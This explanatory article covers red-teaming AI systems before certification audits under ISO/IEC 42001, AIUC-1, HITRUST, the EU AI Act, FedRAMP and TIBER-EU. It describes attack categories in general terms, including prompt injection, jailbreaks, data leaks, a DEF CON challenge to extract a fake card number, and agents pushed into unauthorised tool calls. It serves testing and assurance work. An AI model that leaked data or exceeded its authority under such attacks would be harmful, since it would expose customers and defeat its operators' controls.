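# Pre-certification red-teaming of AI systems

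## Certification audits and the testing done before them

Pre-certification red-teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's consent, before an outside auditor examines the system or the organisation that runs it. Staff or hired specialists act as a hostile or careless user might, trying to make the system leak data, ignore its instructions or take an action it should refuse. They record how each failure happened so that engineers can fix it. The audit that follows leads to certification, a third party's formal statement that a system or organisation meets stated requirements. Companies seek certification partly because customers ask for it. According to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), Microsoft's supplier programme requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to obtain certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

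The main reason to pay testers before a certification audit is that a weakness found by an auditor can go on formal record and delay the certificate. Certification bodies, the organisations that audit applicants and grant or refuse certificates, follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems in general and ISO/IEC 42006 for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from an Indian accreditation board, reproduces much of both. Under those rules, an auditor who finds that the applicant does not meet a requirement must write a nonconformity, a formal record of the requirement and the evidence. The auditor may not downgrade it to an "opportunity for improvement" or suggest a cause or remedy. The certification body owns the report and cannot grant a certificate until it has verified the repair of every major nonconformity. At the next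 annual visit, its auditors review what the applicant did about the recorded nonconformities.

When an applicant's own tester finds a weakness two months before the audit, the report goes straight to the engineers, and the applicant decides who else reads it, apart from any legal reporting duties. Certification bodies use this argument to sell early reviews. *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Pre-Certification Assessment*, from the British certification body BSI, offers guidance "without formal consequences" and a lower risk of failing the audit. Such a readiness assessment looks for gaps, but only the audit decides certification. Demand for these reviews seems plausible, since Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Internal Audit Guide for 2026* reports that 78% of business executives lack strong confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days.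 Bright Defense is a vendor that benefits when executives worry about audits, but the audit rules would give applicants a reason to test early even without that figure.

### Who takes part

The applicant is the company seeking certification. The tester is the applicant's employee or contractor and reports to it. The certification body supplies the auditors and decides whether to certify the applicant. An accreditation body, often a national one, confirms that the certification body is competent and impartial. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company that calls itself "certified by ISO" is describing its certificate incorrectly.

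Accreditation is voluntary. ISO advises applicants to check whether a certification body is accredited, but says an unaccredited one may still be reputable. Sigman, an auditor at the assessment firm Schellman, tells applicants to contract only with accredited bodies. Each year, an accreditation body reviews a certification body's procedures, audit methods and staff competence, and watches its auditors at work in a "witness audit". Schellman is accredited and gains from Sigman's advice, but Sigman also points out that, before ISO had published the final text of ISO 42001, one organisation announced that it was the first to hold a certificate.

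The rules allow a certification body to check whether an applicant is ready for an audit, but not to give the applicant company-specific advice, recommend a particular fix or carry out the applicant's internal audits.

### Certifying an organisation and certifying an agent

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and controls through which an organisation governs its AI. Its annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The applicant chooses the ones that apply and justifies the choice in a statement of applicability. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) explains that the certificate's scope lists the AI systems it covers and the applicant's role towards them as user, provider or developer. The certificate confirms that the organisation manages those systems as the standard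 requires, but not that any of them will withstand an attack.

Other schemes certify the system itself. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which plan steps and use tools to pursue a goal. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes it as an assessment of one specific deployment. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation under the scheme, says an auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then face thousands of adversarial prompts before a certificate is issued. AIUC, the company behind the standard, accredits the auditors itself, so the chain of accreditation is shorter than in other schemes.

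If a customer-support agent gives one customer another customer's address, a product scheme like AIUC-1 treats this as direct evidence against the agent being certified. An ISO 42001 auditor would ask whether the organisation foresaw the risk, chose a control and has been operating it. An applicant can therefore use one red-team report in both kinds of audit, as evidence about the product in one and about the organisation's risk management in the other.

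### The management-system audit, step by step

Preparation starts with paperwork that only the applicant can produce. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) begins with the applicant's role and the scope of the management system, then covers an impact assessment (what the AI could do to people and society) and a risk assessment, which together determine the controls. An optional gap analysis comes next, in which a reviewer compares what the organisation has designed and put in place with what the standard requires, and lists the differences.

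Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to audit themselves at planned intervals, under a programme that sets the scope, criteria and methods. Sigman's signs that an applicant is ready include having completed internal audits and dealt with the nonconformities they raised. Certification auditors must report on the applicant's internal audit process, so they may see weaknesses recorded in the internal audit file, which limits how private early testing can be.

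In stage 1, the first formal visit, auditors review the applicant's documents and readiness. According to Tamura, they spend one or two days reading the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability, and meeting the people responsible. They report "areas of concern", problems that could become nonconformities in stage 2. The certification body may postpone or cancel stage 2 based on what they find. Stage 2 typically follows 4 to 12 weeks after stage 1, and if the gap exceeds six months, the applicant may have to repeat stage 1.

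Stage 2 tests whether the controls work in practice and whether the organisation follows its own policies. It lasts three to nine days or more according to Tamura, and one to three weeks according to Sigman, depending on the scope. The rulebook's open-ended list of ways to gather information names three: interviews, observation of work, and review of documents and records. It does not mention attacking the AI system. Auditors work from samples, and at the closing meeting they must tell the applicant that this leaves some uncertainty. They then recommend for or against certification, and people who took no part in the audit make the decision.

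A certificate lasts three years. Annual surveillance audits each take about a third as long as the initial audit and cover changes, complaints and a sample of the controls. A full recertification audit then starts the cycle again. An AI product may change many times in a year, so the system in use at a surveillance audit can differ considerably from the one the applicant tested before stage 1.

### What red-teaming is

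The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often under controlled conditions and together with the people who built the system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed for the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The expression "red team" took hold in the United States during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams to probe classified computer systems. Commercial security firms adopted the practice, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

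Red-teaming has kept a broader meaning in the military than in AI. Oren (2026) argues in *Maximize Your Returns* that a US Army red team should not only play the enemy but also question the assumptions behind a plan while the planners are still writing it. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to do the same. They object that companies mostly attack models they have already built, when a red team could have asked at the outset whether the project needed AI at all. This criticism also applies to pre-certification testing, which by definition happens late. The testing can reveal how an agent fails, but it will seldom persuade a company that has already scheduled its audit to drop the agent.

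Penetration testing is easy to confuse with red-teaming. In a penetration test, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors working under set constraints try to defeat a system's security features. An AI red team may do that too, but it also looks for harmful behaviour that breaks no security feature, such as giving dangerous advice to an ordinary user. The boundary between the two is disputed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of the older security practice, and that AI red teams would test more thoroughly if they also attacked the ordinary software around the model.

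A benchmark uses the same questions for every model so that people can compare scores, whereas a red-teamer adjusts each attempt in response to the model's last reply. An audit compares evidence with written requirements, but a red team can report a problem even if it breaks none of them.

### Why reading the documents is not enough

In August 2023, thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, signed up to attack eight large language models in an event co-hosted by the White House. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* recounts that one challenge was to make a model reveal a fake credit card number. Participants attacked by typing ordinary sentences and needed no malicious code or stolen password. A policy for such a system would forbid it to disclose card numbers, and the developer would put the same prohibition in the model's instructions. An auditor could find both documents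 in order and still not know whether a well-chosen prompt would make the model reveal one.

Trying the paragraph once would not settle the matter either, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same input can produce a refusal one time and the card number the next. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a defined harmful result, is specific to the session in which testers measured it, and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They recommend repeated runs. An attack that works one time in twenty will fail in a single trial 95% of the time, but if a thousand customers each try it once, about fifty will succeed.

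### Where the testing falls

Firms that sell certification preparation schedule red-teaming after the known gaps are closed. SISA, a security company, offers a gap analysis, then help with implementation, then a pre-certification review with optional red-teaming. This order saves money because testers who start earlier spend paid days finding problems the gap analysis has already listed. AIUC-1 follows a similar order (gap assessment, repairs, adversarial testing, audit), and Sigman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. However, the adversarial testing in that sequence is part of the certification process, so an applicant who wants to test the agent privately first has to do so before AIUC does.

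For ISO 42001, the best time to red-team is before stage 1. A serious finding between the two stages could force the applicant to make significant changes to its management system, and the certification body would then have to consider repeating all or part of stage 1. The weeks between the stages suit smaller jobs, such as checking that earlier repairs still hold. The durations in the timeline below are Tamura's and describe ISO 42001 audits. The placement of red-teaming is a recommendation, since the audit sequence doesn't include it.

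| Step | Who does it | Usual length | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap analysis (optional) | Applicant or a hired reviewer | Varies | List of unmet requirements |
| Closing the gaps | Applicant | Varies | New controls, policies and records |
| **Red-teaming** | Tester | Varies | Documented, reproducible weaknesses |
| Repairs and retesting | Applicant and tester | Varies | Fixed system, list of remaining risks |
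| Internal audit | Applicant or a hired auditor | Varies | Internal report and corrective actions |
| Stage 1 | Certification body | 1–2 days | Areas of concern |
| Interval | Applicant | 4–12 weeks | Corrections, last retests |
| Stage 2 | Certification body | 3–9 days or more | Nonconformities, recommendation |
| Decision | Certification body, by people outside the audit team | Varies | Certificate valid for three years, or refusal |
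| Surveillance | Certification body | 2–5 days or more, every year | Certificate kept, suspended or withdrawn |

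## How a readiness assessment differs from a pass-fail evaluation

A pass-fail evaluation decides whether a system or organisation meets a requirement, whereas a readiness assessment only looks for gaps. Both can involve the same people, the same agent and even the same prompts. They differ in what everyone agreed beforehand about the purpose of the test and how its result would be used.

| Point | Readiness assessment | Pass-fail evaluation |
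|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find as many weaknesses as possible | Decide whether a requirement is met |
| Criteria | Open: testers may report anything that looks harmful | Fixed before the test starts |
| System version | May change during the work | Frozen until the test ends |
| Choice of attacks | Testers go where they expect failure and follow up whatever works | A defined sample |
| Reader of the report | The applicant's engineers and managers | The body that decides |
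| Consequence | Repairs | A certificate, a refusal or a demand for changes |
| Public claim | That a named reviewer carried out the assessment | That a named system or organisation met a named requirement |

In a readiness assessment, open criteria let a tester report a problem that nobody thought to list in advance. A support agent that promises impossible delivery dates may break no rule on a security checklist, but its owner would still want to know. Open criteria would be unfair in a pass-fail evaluation, because an evaluator could make the standard stricter for one applicant after seeing the results, or looser for another.

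Whether a system can change during testing depends on the purpose of the test. If a readiness tester finds a serious hole, engineers can close it the next day and the tester can then attack the new version. A pass-fail evaluator who allowed this would certify a system that nobody had tested in full. On an archived page from 2020, FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services, tells providers not to change a system while assessors are testing it.

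Few real schemes match either column completely. Some readiness reviews have a minimum standard, and some official tests end without a verdict.

### Why one result cannot stand in for the other

A readiness tester chooses each attack based on the result of the last one. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on ten subjects, and one of them makes a chatbot reveal private data. The tester spends the next 90 attempts on variations of that prompt, and 60 of them work. The log now shows 61 successes in 100 attempts. This is good evidence that the weakness exists and that an attacker who knows about it can exploit it easily. But it contains almost no information about how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, because ordinary customers do not send 90 variations of one trick. The failure rate for them could be one in ten thousand.

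Reporting only the best result inflates the measured success rate, even if the tester never adapts an attack. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. Each prompt has about a 7% chance of working three or more times, so there is about a 97% chance that the most successful prompt will show a rate of 30% or more. Running that prompt again and counting only the new attempts corrects the error.

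Changing the system during testing can also make the testers' average success rate misleading. If they make 80 attempts on each of five successive versions and succeed 40 times in all, the average is 10%. But all 40 successes may have come from the first version, in which case the rate was 50% for that version and 0% for the other four.

A fixed sample errs in the opposite direction. Suppose an evaluator draws 200 requests at random from a chatbot's ordinary traffic, and the chatbot fails only on a wording that turns up once in 100,000 requests. Only about one such sample in 500 would contain the wording, so the chatbot would almost always pass. But attackers who discover the wording can use it every time and share it with others.

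Filling the sample with known attacks instead of ordinary requests makes the test more like a real attack, but differences remain. The evaluator chose those attacks before anyone had studied this chatbot's defences, whereas a determined attacker will study the defences and design an attack to get around them. The sample's result is an estimate of how the chatbot handles requests like those in the sample, with a margin of error that depends on the sample's size.

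An applicant can also spoil a fixed sample by practising on it. If engineers block 200 prompts by their exact wording, the chatbot will pass a test that uses those prompts but may still fail when someone rephrases one. Readiness testers therefore need different prompts from the ones an evaluator will use.

### Readiness work by certification bodies

The early review that BSI sells for ISO/IEC 42001 closely matches a readiness assessment. BSI calls it voluntary and advisory. Its reviewers give an overview of how mature the applicant's AI management system is. Before committing to an audit, the applicant can also use the review to estimate the staff, money and time it will need. BSI also carries out certification audits, so the ban on certifiers giving company-specific advice limits the fixes its reviewers can suggest. The review covers only the management system, so a company that wants someone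 to attack its agent would need to arrange that separately.

A review can follow the steps of an official assessment and still be only preparation. In October 2026 BSI launched an assessment for biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, including remote identification of people and emotion recognition. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the assessors follow the procedure in the Act's Annex VII. They review the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. Where the Act requires a third-party assessment, only a notified body, an organisation authorised by a national authority, can carry it out. BSI was not yet a notified body at launch, so it runs the service as a pilot that helps applicants prepare.

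BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had granted it temporary accreditation for this work, but accreditation does not give an assessor the legal authority of a notified body. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* still advertises "Accredited CE certification", referring to the mark a product must carry to show that it meets EU rules. A provider that reads only that page could buy the pilot believing that it will satisfy the law. DEKRA, a German testing company, also has Dutch accreditation and had not announced its designation as a notified body by October. Providers still have time to use the pilot as practice, since the Act's requirements for these systems now start on December 2, 2027.

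In the same month, BSI launched a test for applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarisation tools. The test can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language, and BSI gives the customer an evaluation of strengths and areas for improvement. Such a test uses fixed measures, as a pass-fail evaluation does, but it gives a pass or fail result only if someone has set a minimum score beforehand.

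### FedRAMP's readiness report and its full assessment

For years, FedRAMP ran an optional readiness step, with a minimum standard, alongside its full assessment. According to *Preparation*, a legacy FedRAMP page, a cloud provider hired a recognised independent assessor to check whether its service could meet federal mandates and technical security requirements. The assessor looked more at working technology than at documents, and the provider did not yet need a complete security plan. If FedRAMP approved the assessor's report, it listed the service publicly as "FedRAMP Ready".

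FedRAMP's *3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide* tells assessors not to submit a report until they have confirmed that the service meets every federal mandate and believe it can obtain authorisation. A provider that fell short was therefore not supposed to reach FedRAMP's review. Federal agencies could also read the approved reports. The process looked for gaps, as a readiness assessment does, but it ended in a public label that a provider could fail to get.

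FedRAMP's *Authorization*, also a legacy page, describes the more extensive full assessment, in which an assessor tests the security controls, validates vulnerability scans, carries out a penetration test and writes a report with a recommendation. The provider adds a plan and timetable for fixing the remaining weaknesses. A federal agency official then decides whether the agency may use the service. The official can ask for more repairs or accept some of the remaining risk, so a service may be authorised with known weaknesses. Finally, FedRAMP reviews the documents to see whether other agencies can rely on them.

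The label and the authorisation therefore supported different conclusions. According to FedRAMP's (2025) agency playbook, "Ready" meant that a service was more likely to complete the authorisation process. The label was a forecast about the provider, and an agency that wanted to use the service still had to carry out the authorisation.

FedRAMP retired its "FedRAMP Ready" label in 2026. *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* gives July 28 as the last day for submissions, and FedRAMP moved existing holders to a "Legacy FedRAMP Ready" status (FedRAMP, 2026). It replaced the label with an entry-level certification, Class A, which opened to applicants on August 3. Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together* says that legacy holders must convert to a full certification by November 17, 2026, or by the end of their current annual assessment, whichever is later.

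Under the new FedRAMP (2026) certification rules, a provider can still base a Class A application on a readiness report, or on certain other security audits, from the past 12 months. It must also document how it meets 24 further rules, on matters such as logging changes and restricting network traffic. Once the service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. The readiness report is one piece of evidence in a decision that has its own criteria, and a red-team report can serve the same purpose in an AI audit.

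### TIBER-EU, an official test without a pass or fail

The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees a much more demanding kind of test, TIBER-EU, and does not give it a pass mark. TIBER-EU is a framework for simulated cyberattacks on banks and other important financial firms. The ECB and the EU's national central banks developed it, and the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* lists 20 countries that have adopted it since 2018. Although it was not designed for AI systems, it is a well-developed example of red-teaming that an authority supervises closely without grading.

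Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a specialist firm studies who might attack a bank and how. Testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and try to reach "flags", which are agreed targets in the systems behind its most important functions. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the defenders respond as they would to real criminals. The testers have a plan but can depart from it, and the ECB expects them to find another way to the flag when something blocks them. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", help or information that lets them continue, so that the test also covers the later stages of an attack.

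Such a test would make a poor exam because two banks face different simulated attackers, different flags and different amounts of help, so counting the flags that testers reached would not show which bank was safer. The ECB's stated reasons for avoiding a pass-fail result are mostly about cooperation and learning. It wants the bank, the testers and the authority to trust each other and work together, which it considers necessary for meaningful results, and it wants the bank to learn from its strengths and weaknesses. It also reminds authorities that the tests are "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments" and asks them to keep this in mind when following up on the results.

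After the test, the testers and the defenders each write a report, then go through the attack together step by step. They discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and resources, and explore untried attacks in a joint exercise. If the bank received a mark that fell with every admission, its staff would have good reason to say less.

After the test, the authority signs an attestation that the bank ran it according to the framework. The attestation gives the dates, the functions covered, any functions left untested and whether the testers met the required standards. The ECB's list of minimum contents does not include the number of flags reached. A bank whose defences failed can receive the same attestation as one whose defences held, if both followed the procedure and the authority approved their summary reports and repair plans.

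An EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms requires certain institutions to undergo such a test at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, describes the test as both a learning experience and a supervisory tool. The bank's supervisors receive the results. A bank cannot fail because the testers succeed, but the ECB can stop a badly run test and order the bank to repeat it, or in exceptional cases withhold the attestation.

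### Verdict or diagnosis

One argument for a pass-fail result is that it makes systems easier to compare. A buyer choosing between two AI agents learns little from two red-team reports if one tester worked for three days and the other for three weeks. If both agents were tested against the same criteria, the buyer can at least see which met them. FedRAMP relies on shared criteria for its "do once, use many" approach, in which one agency reuses the security documents from another agency's authorisation.

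A verdict also gives companies a clear incentive, because managers who cannot sell a product until it passes will probably fund repairs they might otherwise postpone. From December 2027, some makers of biometric AI will face this restriction in the EU.

But the same incentive can push companies to pass the test instead of making the product safer. An applicant may keep a risky feature out of scope or tune the system to the expected questions, and an engineer who knows of a weakness has a reason to keep quiet. In a readiness assessment, reporting the weakness has little consequence beyond the time needed to repair it. The ECB's argument about trust applies even more strongly here, since a private tester reports only to the applicant.

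The weakness of a diagnosis is that nobody has to act on it. The ECB addresses this by requiring a remediation plan that covers the measures, their expected completion dates, the staff responsible and the risks of leaving the work undone. The authority must approve the plan before it issues the attestation. A company that red-teams its own agent has no outside authority checking its plan, so a senior manager should approve it. Otherwise the company may pay for an honest report and then ignore it.

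Before an audit, there is a stronger case for diagnosing problems than for giving a verdict, because the audit will give one anyway. A pass mark on the early test would tempt the team to stop looking for problems once it had passed, when the purpose of testing early is to find what the team has missed. An applicant that wants a practice pass-fail test can run one after the repairs, using a frozen version of the system and prompts the engineers have not seen.

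### What a firm may claim afterwards

After a readiness assessment, a firm may say who carried it out, when, and which standard and system it covered. If the firm has applied for certification, it may say so. It may not call itself certified or compliant, or say that it passed, because the reviewer did not decide any of those things.

FedRAMP's detailed rules on such claims are a useful model for other firms. In its 2025 playbook, FedRAMP does not recognise terms such as "FedRAMP Compliant" or "FedRAMP Equivalent". Its *Brand Guidance for Cloud Service Providers* lets a provider call a product "FedRAMP Certified" only if it has met several conditions, including an official letter, an independent assessment and an active listing under the product's name. FedRAMP warns in its brand policy that falsely suggesting certification may infringe a registered trademark.

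Under FedRAMP's messaging advice, for example, a company with a Class B certification may not say it is on its way to Class C, and a company that certified six products and then added a seventh may not describe all seven as certified. An AI company could make the same mistakes by announcing that it is "on track" for a certificate after a favourable readiness review, or by letting a review of one agent appear to cover its whole range.

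Under FedRAMP's old rules, "ready" was an official status with published conditions. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such status, so a company that calls itself "ISO 42001 ready" is giving its own or its reviewer's opinion. Tamura suggests that applicants can use a readiness assessment to reassure customers while they work towards certification. An applicant can do this honestly with a plain statement such as "In March an outside reviewer compared our AI management system with ISO/IEC 42001. We do not yet hold a certificate."

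Claims about red-teaming need the same restraint. Testing cannot support the claim "Our agent is secure against prompt injection", because the testers may have stopped just before they found a flaw. A firm could instead say that two testers spent ten days attacking a named version, and that it has fixed the serious flaws they found and had the fixes retested. This statement would cover only that version, so the firm should withdraw or update it when the agent changes significantly. A customer can check such statements with the questions that Biometric Update advises organisations to ask about AI assurance services: what the assessor examines, against which requirements, who the assessor is, and what others will recognise the resulting certificate for.

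## What formal audits ask about adversarial testing

ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, HITRUST's AI security certification and AIUC-1 set no numerical limit on how often attacks may succeed, so the applicant or an assessor decides what result is good enough. China's standard for generative AI services gives pass marks, but its test relies on a stored bank of questions. An applicant should read the requirements before hiring testers, because an accurate red-team report may still lack something the auditor needs, such as the version of the system, a signature or a record of who approved the repairs.

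### ISO/IEC 42001: tests the applicant chooses

ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention red-teaming. The nearest control, A.6.2.4, requires an organisation to define and document measures for verifying and validating its AI system, and to specify criteria for their use. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. The standard's guidance on this control mentions test methods and tools, the choice of test data and release criteria. Red-teaming can be one of these methods, but an applicant could satisfy the control with other tests.

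Red-teaming more often enters the audit through the risk assessment. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI (clause 6.1.2) and choose how to treat them (clause 6.1.3). Suppose a company's risk register lists prompt injection (input text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions), and its treatment plan includes a red-team exercise every six months. The auditor can ask for the last two reports and record a nonconformity if one is missing. A company that chose input filters instead has not committed to these exercises. The standard sets no interval for adversarial testing, but clause 8.2 requires organisations to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals or when they propose significant changes.

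Auditors from the certification body LRQA require a client to show that its assessment of AI-specific risks is relevant and appropriate to the work the certificate covers, according to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. A bank whose chatbot can read account details would struggle to defend a risk register that omits prompt injection. The auditors also check that the client's procedures, and the results of applying them, are consistent with its policies and objectives. They meet the client every day to discuss findings and finalize the grades for those findings at the end of the visit, so someone who can explain the red-team report should be available throughout.

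Clause 10.2 covers corrective action. When an organisation fails to meet a requirement, including one it set for itself, it must correct the problem, deal with the consequences and look for the cause. It must also check whether similar problems exist elsewhere, take whatever action is needed and review whether that action worked. Auditors can ask for records of the problem, the action and the result.

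Not every red-team finding triggers this clause. If a company's release criteria prohibit its chatbot from disclosing another customer's address, and testers obtain one from the live chatbot, the company has failed its own requirement and the clause applies. If the company had no such rule, the finding belongs first in the risk assessment, where it may lead to a new rule.

Auditors may want to see the tests as well as a summary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, which accompany the industry group's own AI controls, direct auditors to verify the results of independent assessments and the functional, performance and security testing behind them. ISO 42001 auditors do not have to follow these guidelines, but an applicant that keeps its test logs will be ready for an auditor who does.

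### The EU AI Act: resilience that the provider must demonstrate

The EU AI Act requires only high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or identifies them remotely by their faces, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Most customer-service chatbots are not high-risk under the Act.

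Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article names attacks such as poisoning the training data, tampering with pre-trained components, crafting inputs that cause the model to make a mistake, and attacking confidentiality. It does not prescribe red-teaming, but a provider would find it hard to show that the system resists these attacks without trying some of them. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

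The provider also sets the metrics and probabilistic thresholds for testing. Article 9 requires it to define them before it tests, and to test before the system goes on sale. A provider that red-teams first and then picks a threshold to fit the results would not comply. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the article's legal terms to those of machine-learning research, partly to inform that work and the technical standards. Until shared methods exist, a provider needs to write down why its threshold suits the system's purpose.

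Providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, assess their own systems under Annex VI. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. No outside auditor takes part, though market surveillance authorities can examine the system later. A provider of biometric AI may use Annex VI only if it has fully applied the relevant EU-recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use Annex VII, the third-party procedure rehearsed in BSI's biometric pilot. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by the law covering that product, with parts of Annex VII added.

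Under either annex, the technical documentation must include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A red-team report meant for this documentation needs the logs, date and signatures from the start. The provider must also repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, so the report should identify the version the testers attacked.

Under Annex VII, the notified body can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can obtain access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking and making a reasoned request. It may test the system again during later audits. A thorough red-team report could spare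 a provider some of these requests and tests, but the provider cannot insist that the notified body rely on it.

A provider can also gather evidence in a regulatory sandbox, where a public authority supervises an AI system's development and testing for a limited time. The authority then writes an exit report on the activities and results and, if asked, gives the provider written proof of what it completed successfully. The provider may use both documents in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take them positively into account, to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. The documents do not replace the assessment, but they give a notified body the authority's account of the testing as well as the provider's.

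The amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date of the rules for all the listed sensitive uses, including biometric AI, from August 2026 to December 2027. The start date of the rules for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

### HITRUST: a yearly assessment and a response to it

HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certifications are common in healthcare, also certifies the security of deployed AI systems. Companies apply for this alongside one of its general security certifications. HITRUST requires a security assessment of the AI system at least once a year, which can take the form of red-teaming, and the company must then address the results. A red-team report with many serious findings can therefore support an application if the records show what the company did about them.

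In HITRUST's version of a readiness assessment, a company scores its own controls with HITRUST's software, alone or with a consultant, to see where it falls short. HITRUST grants no certification on this basis. In a validated assessment, an external assessor authorised by HITRUST tests the controls and checks the company's scores against evidence. HITRUST then reviews the assessor's work and decides whether to certify the company. If the scores are too low, the company can receive a validated report without a certification.

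HITRUST's scores measure how fully the company has put each control in place, so the pass mark does not limit how many attacks may succeed. If the company notices during its readiness assessment that nobody has tested the AI system for 18 months, it still has time to hire a red team, but if the external assessor notices this, it will lower the score for that control.

### AIUC-1: outside testing every three months

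Of the five schemes, AIUC-1 has the most detailed requirements for attacking an AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) reproduced the version it released on July 15, 2026 in a filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. As AIUC's *Response to Consultation* shows, requirement B001, "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", calls for a testing programme that covers hostile inputs and prompt injection. The applicant should:

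- draw up a classification of the attacks it faces, for example from NIST's published categories
- run tests at least quarterly, including red-teaming, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block) and simulated malicious use of the agent's tools
- keep test cases, methods and outcomes in secure storage with restricted access
- assign an owner and a deadline to each repair according to its severity

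Requirement D004 covers tool calls, in which an agent uses other software, for example to look up an order or send a payment. At least every three months, outside experts must test whether the agent can take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. Outside experts must test equally often for harmful outputs, out-of-scope answers, invented facts and any other outputs that the applicant's own risk classification lists as high-risk.

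AIUC's example of audit evidence concerns an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The applicant shows the agent's transaction limits, its log of tool calls and the settings that restrict it to approved tools. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and retest, and the risk that remains after the repairs. AIUC also argues that testing only the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. A team preparing for AIUC-1 should therefore attack the finished agent, with its tools and permissions connected.

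A private red-team exercise fits best under requirement C002, which covers the applicant's internal testing before it deploys significant changes. AIUC expects documented results, a risk assessment of each problem and approval from a designated person. It lists adversarial prompting as an example of a suitable test. Under E004, the applicant must decide which changes need formal approval. AIUC's examples include a new model, a material change to the agent's standing instructions, and a change that raises or lowers evaluation results by 10%. The applicant can use the private exercise as evidence for C002 but still needs the outside tests under B001 and D004.

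Neither B001 nor D004 sets a maximum attack success rate. Applicants can repair problems that the certification tests expose. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide on the website of a customer-service agent, the testing stage ends once vulnerabilities "are identified and mitigated". This part of the process resembles a readiness assessment, though it leads to a certificate. An applicant that wants to know how many failures AIUC will accept, and how it will retest repairs, should ask before the tests begin.

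Sigman describes the four steps. In the gap assessment, AIUC's team collects the applicant's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures, and sets up the technical environment. It then helps the applicant close the gaps. Next, AIUC tests how the agent performs in production against attacks based on real-world threats, looking for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented facts and harmful outputs. Finally, an independent auditor evaluates the evidence and determines whether the agent conforms to the standard.

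AIUC, not the auditor, issues the certificate. Under the division of work that Schellman (2026) announced in February, AIUC also carries out the technical evaluations, while Schellman collects audit evidence and reports on it. BSI likewise audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Critics can fairly question this arrangement because AIUC helps applicants prepare, tests their agents and certifies them. In November, Sensiba (2026) announced that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service.

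AIUC appears to vary the number of tests by agent. Schellman, like Sensiba, puts the figure in the thousands. KPMG (2026), the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain the certificate, reported more than 900 technical tests of its platform aIQ Capture. Those tests also covered invented facts and content safety, so not all of them were attacks. A customer learns little from such a count without the number of different attacks and the results.

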